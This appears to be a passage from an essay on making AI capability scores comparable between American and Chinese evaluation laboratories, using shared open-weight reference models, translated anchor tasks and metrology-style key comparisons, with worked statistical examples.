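One Epoch point corresponds to about 35 CAISI points between V4 and Opus 4.6, and about 71 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A straight line from V4 to GPT-5.5 would put Opus 4.6 at 153.3, at the bottom edge of its interval. The difference between the two ratios could be due to chance or to CAISI's heavy weighting of cyber and abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 was far ahead.

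A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it in software engineering. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. This describes models better, but estimating each extra ability takes more data.

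Index scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. Lee's figure for Fable 5.1 was 164, but by October the score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If two governments had agreed on a limit of 165, the model would have crossed it without changing. To prevent this, their agreement would have to name a frozen version of the scale.

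Scores can be on different scales even when they are computed with the same software. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added many private benchmarks. According to a summary page titled *Epoch AI*, the two sets of index scores aren't directly comparable because too few results connect the private data to the public data.

### Why models are harder to link than students

The simplest way to link two tests is to give both to the same test-takers, and here AI testers have a large advantage over school testers. Students get tired and learn from the first test, but a downloaded model does neither. A laboratory can run it on both tests in any order, and another laboratory can repeat the comparison years later with the same file.

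But there are few models to test. Epoch AI tracks 240, according to its page on *Claude Opus 4.5*, and a joint exercise might use a dozen. If six American and six Chinese models each attempted an item once, and about half succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 57 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. PISA can detect much smaller differences because thousands of students answer each item. AI testers would mostly have to look for differences across groups of similar items instead of on single items.

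Many models are also closely related. Epoch AI's data include six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, all from September 2024. If the models' errors have an average correlation of 0.8, the six provide only as much information for estimating a link as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent models. Companies also train models on other models' output, so models from different companies or countries can be related even if their names don't show it.

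There is also no obvious population of AI models to sample. PISA can draw a representative sample of the 15-year-olds in a country's schools, but nobody can say what a representative sample of American models would be. Choosing twelve reference models is therefore always partly a matter of judgement.

Contamination does more damage in the shared anchor tasks than in ordinary test items. Suppose an American and a Chinese model of equal ability would each solve 30 of 50 shared tasks, but the Chinese model has memorised four it would otherwise fail, so it solves 34. If each model then scores 70% on its own country's test, a statistician will conclude that the Chinese test is harder, because an apparently stronger model got the same score on it. The conversion will then raise the scores of every model that took the Chinese test, including those that were not trained on the shared tasks.

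Open-weight models are the natural choice for shared reference models, but Epoch AI warns that there is some evidence their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. Public benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart reported that, of the eight Epoch AI had reviewed most recently in October, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and could not grade the other four because they provided too little information.

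Benchmarks typically become saturated within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. By its figures, the best models gain 14 index points a year. At that pace, the best score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would rise from 50% to about 95% in one year, while on one as shallow as WeirdML it would take about three years to pass 95%. Anchor items for AI tests may therefore be useless by the second testing cycle, whereas PISA can reuse items from one cycle to the next.

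### When the conversion depends on who built the anchors

Suppose an American laboratory reports ability in log-odds on scale A and a Chinese laboratory does the same on scale B. Both run three open-weight models.

| Reference model | Scale A | Scale B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The average difference is 0.6, so the laboratories convert a score on B to scale A by adding 0.6. A model with 1.9 on B gets 2.5 on A. The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the standard error of the shift is 0.1 / √3, or about 0.06. With only three anchors, the 95% margin is 4.3 times the standard error, or about 0.25. The usual rule of doubling the standard error would give 0.12, which is too small.

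Adding a constant also assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. The anchors are slightly more spread out on A, so a conversion that matched the spread as well as the average would multiply distances on B by 1.05. This hardly changes the results for the anchors, but it gives a frontier model with 4.0 on B a score of 4.7 on A instead of 4.6. The uncertainty also grows quickly outside the range of the anchors. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, the models that governments care about most will usually lie outside that range.

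Now suppose the laboratories test more models, and the American-built ones give an average shift of 0.8 while the Chinese-built ones give 0.2. The pooled shift is again 0.6 with six American anchors and three Chinese ones, but it falls to 0.4 with three American and six Chinese. The pooled shift therefore depends on a choice of anchors that has nothing to do with the model whose score the laboratories want to convert.

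Suppose an American and a Chinese model both score 2.0 on scale B, the Chinese test's scale. Adding 0.6 converts both scores to 2.6 on scale A, the American test's scale. But if each model behaves like the anchors from its own country, the American model would actually score 2.8 on scale A and the Chinese model 2.2. On a task of medium difficulty, that 0.6 gap is the difference between success rates of about 50% and 65%. More anchors would make the estimates of both shifts more precise but would not bring the shifts closer together.

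Using a separate conversion for each country doesn't solve the problem. It would predict the two scores on A correctly, but it would also reproduce any advantage American models have on the American test. Converting from A instead would reproduce any advantage the Chinese test gives. The laboratories would also have no rule for a French company's model built on Chinese weights.

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes measures of how much a conversion differs between groups. The basic idea is to take the root-mean-square distance between the groups' conversions and the pooled one, then divide by the standard deviation of the scores. If the two countries have equal weight, the pooled shift is 0.5 and each country's shift is 0.3 away from it. If ability on scale A has a standard deviation of 1, the measure is 0.3, so using one conversion for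 everyone would typically be wrong by nearly a third of a standard deviation.

The laboratories could then look for the cause. If removing questions about national law brought both shifts to 0.5, they could use one conversion for the remaining tasks and report the legal questions separately. If the gap appeared in every kind of task, they should publish both countries' results on both tests and give no converted scores.

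### A calibration procedure

The two laboratories could reduce the need for conversion by running some of the same tests. PISA's methods and the failures in the Network's exercises suggest the following procedure.

1. The laboratories agree on one construct, such as repairing faults in software, and on the scorer, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts.
2. They choose 12 open-weight reference models, with four from each country and four from elsewhere, ranging from weak models to the strongest available. Both check that they have downloaded identical files.
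3. Each laboratory writes 200 new tasks in its own language and keeps them secret.
4. Two people translate each task independently, a third reconciles their versions, and the other laboratory checks the result. Half the tasks go from English into Chinese and half from Chinese into English, so that translation losses don't all fall on one side.
5. Each laboratory runs every reference model on all 400 tasks in both languages. It submits its scores, with their uncertainty, before seeing the other's.
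6. The laboratories exchange the logs for the reference models, look for faults, and publish both the original and the corrected scores.
7. Each laboratory tests its own country's frontier models on the common tasks and reports the results with an uncertainty that includes differences between laboratories.

When the reference models are older than the new secret tasks, they can't have seen those tasks in training, so contamination can't distort the link in the first round.

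The original scores in step 6 matter because debugging makes laboratories look more consistent than they are. The GSM8K debugging, for example, cut the gap between Singapore and the US from 6.5 points to 0.2. If the two institutes ran a new test without comparing logs, their scores would be more likely to differ by about 6.5 points than by 0.2. The declared uncertainty should therefore come from the original scores until a second round with new tasks shows that the laboratories have improved.

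Suppose the American laboratory reports 80% for an American model, and the Chinese laboratory reports 75% for a Chinese one. The choice of tasks contributes 2 points to the standard uncertainty of the gap, translation contributes 1.5, and differences between the laboratories contribute 2.5, judging by their submitted scores for the reference models. If these sources of error are independent, the total is

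√(2² + 1.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

and the 95% margin is about 7 points. A gap of 5 points is then too small to show which model is better. Counting only the choice of tasks would have given a margin of 4 points and a false appearance of certainty.

### How metrologists compare laboratories

National metrology institutes, which maintain standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, already follow a similar procedure. Under a 1999 arrangement, they recognise each other's measurements based on "key comparisons". NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, and China's National Institute of Metrology both take part.

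In a typical key comparison, a pilot laboratory sends the same object, such as a weight or an electrical resistor, to each institute in turn. Each one measures it with its own equipment and submits a value with an uncertainty before it sees the other results. If a value looks anomalous, the pilot laboratory may ask the institute to check its arithmetic but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. The participants then agree on a reference value and calculate each institute's degree of equivalence:

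degree of equivalence = institute's value − reference value

They publish this difference with its own 95% margin. A result of 3 ± 4 is consistent with the reference value, but 3 ± 2 means that the institute has probably overlooked a source of error. For AI, an open-weight reference model would replace the weight, and it would be more convenient because every laboratory could have an exact copy at the same time.

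The kilogram is a precedent for direct comparison between the United States and China, and it suggests that rival governments can accept a shared reference that neither controls. After scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019 in terms of a constant of nature, seven institutes, including the American and Chinese ones, compared the results of their own measurement methods. The two results with the smallest stated uncertainties disagreed, so the institutes adopted a consensus value instead of relying on any one laboratory.

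AI ability has no unit like the kilogram, however, and is more like hardness. Testers measure a metal's Rockwell hardness by pressing a small cone or ball into the surface with fixed forces and measuring the depth. This procedure defines the scale, so changing the forces changes the scale. An AI score of 75% likewise applies only to the tasks, tools and budget used in the test, and a reference value would be a consensus about the procedure's result. Metrologists can still compare hardness measurements because they standardise the procedure in detail.

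A recognized laboratory might still try less hard with its own country's models, or its government might not submit its best one. A good result on the reference models would show only that the laboratory can measure accurately. A government worried about a limit on dangerous capabilities might prefer a low score for its own model, while one seeking prestige might prefer a high score. Letting each laboratory test the other country's downloadable models would catch some of these problems, but testing a closed model would require outside access or a trusted third party.

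### Leaks, revealed methods and cost

Each laboratory has to see the tasks to run them, so either could pass them to its country's developers. The procedure can't prevent this, but it can make leaks easier to detect and less useful. After each round, the laboratories could publish the used tasks and write new ones. They could also use the reference models to check that 150 tasks from the earlier round and 150 new ones were equally hard, then give both sets to a frontier model. With scores around 80%, a gap of more than about 9 points in favour of the old tasks would suggest that the model had seen them. A smaller leak could go unnoticed. Testing a closed model through its developer's servers also shows the developer the tasks. One possible remedy is the EU's power to make developers switch off logging.

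The log of an agent breaking into a network shows the prompts, tools and attack techniques that the laboratory considers effective, and intelligence agencies may not want a rival to learn them. Exchanging logs only for the reference models, on harmless tasks, would remove most of this risk. Logs from ordinary software repairs can reveal a bad parser or a token limit that cuts replies short, but they can't show whether a laboratory is good at getting a model to plan a cyberattack or to stop refusing. The uncertainty between laboratories would therefore have to be larger for dangerous capabilities, and the only way to know how much larger would be to exchange some of the information that governments most want to protect. That is the most serious objection to the procedure, and it probably limits a first agreement between the US and China to capabilities such as mathematics and programming.

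The computing cost looks manageable. If each laboratory ran twelve models on 400 tasks in two languages, three times each, it would need 28,800 runs. At $1.19 a run, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for a very long agent run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, each laboratory would spend about $34,000. Expert labour would cost far more. If each task took ten hours to write and check, the 400 tasks would take 4,000 hours before translation. The laboratories would also have to repeat much of the work every year or so as tasks leaked or became too easy, whereas metrologists can often rely on a key comparison for a decade.
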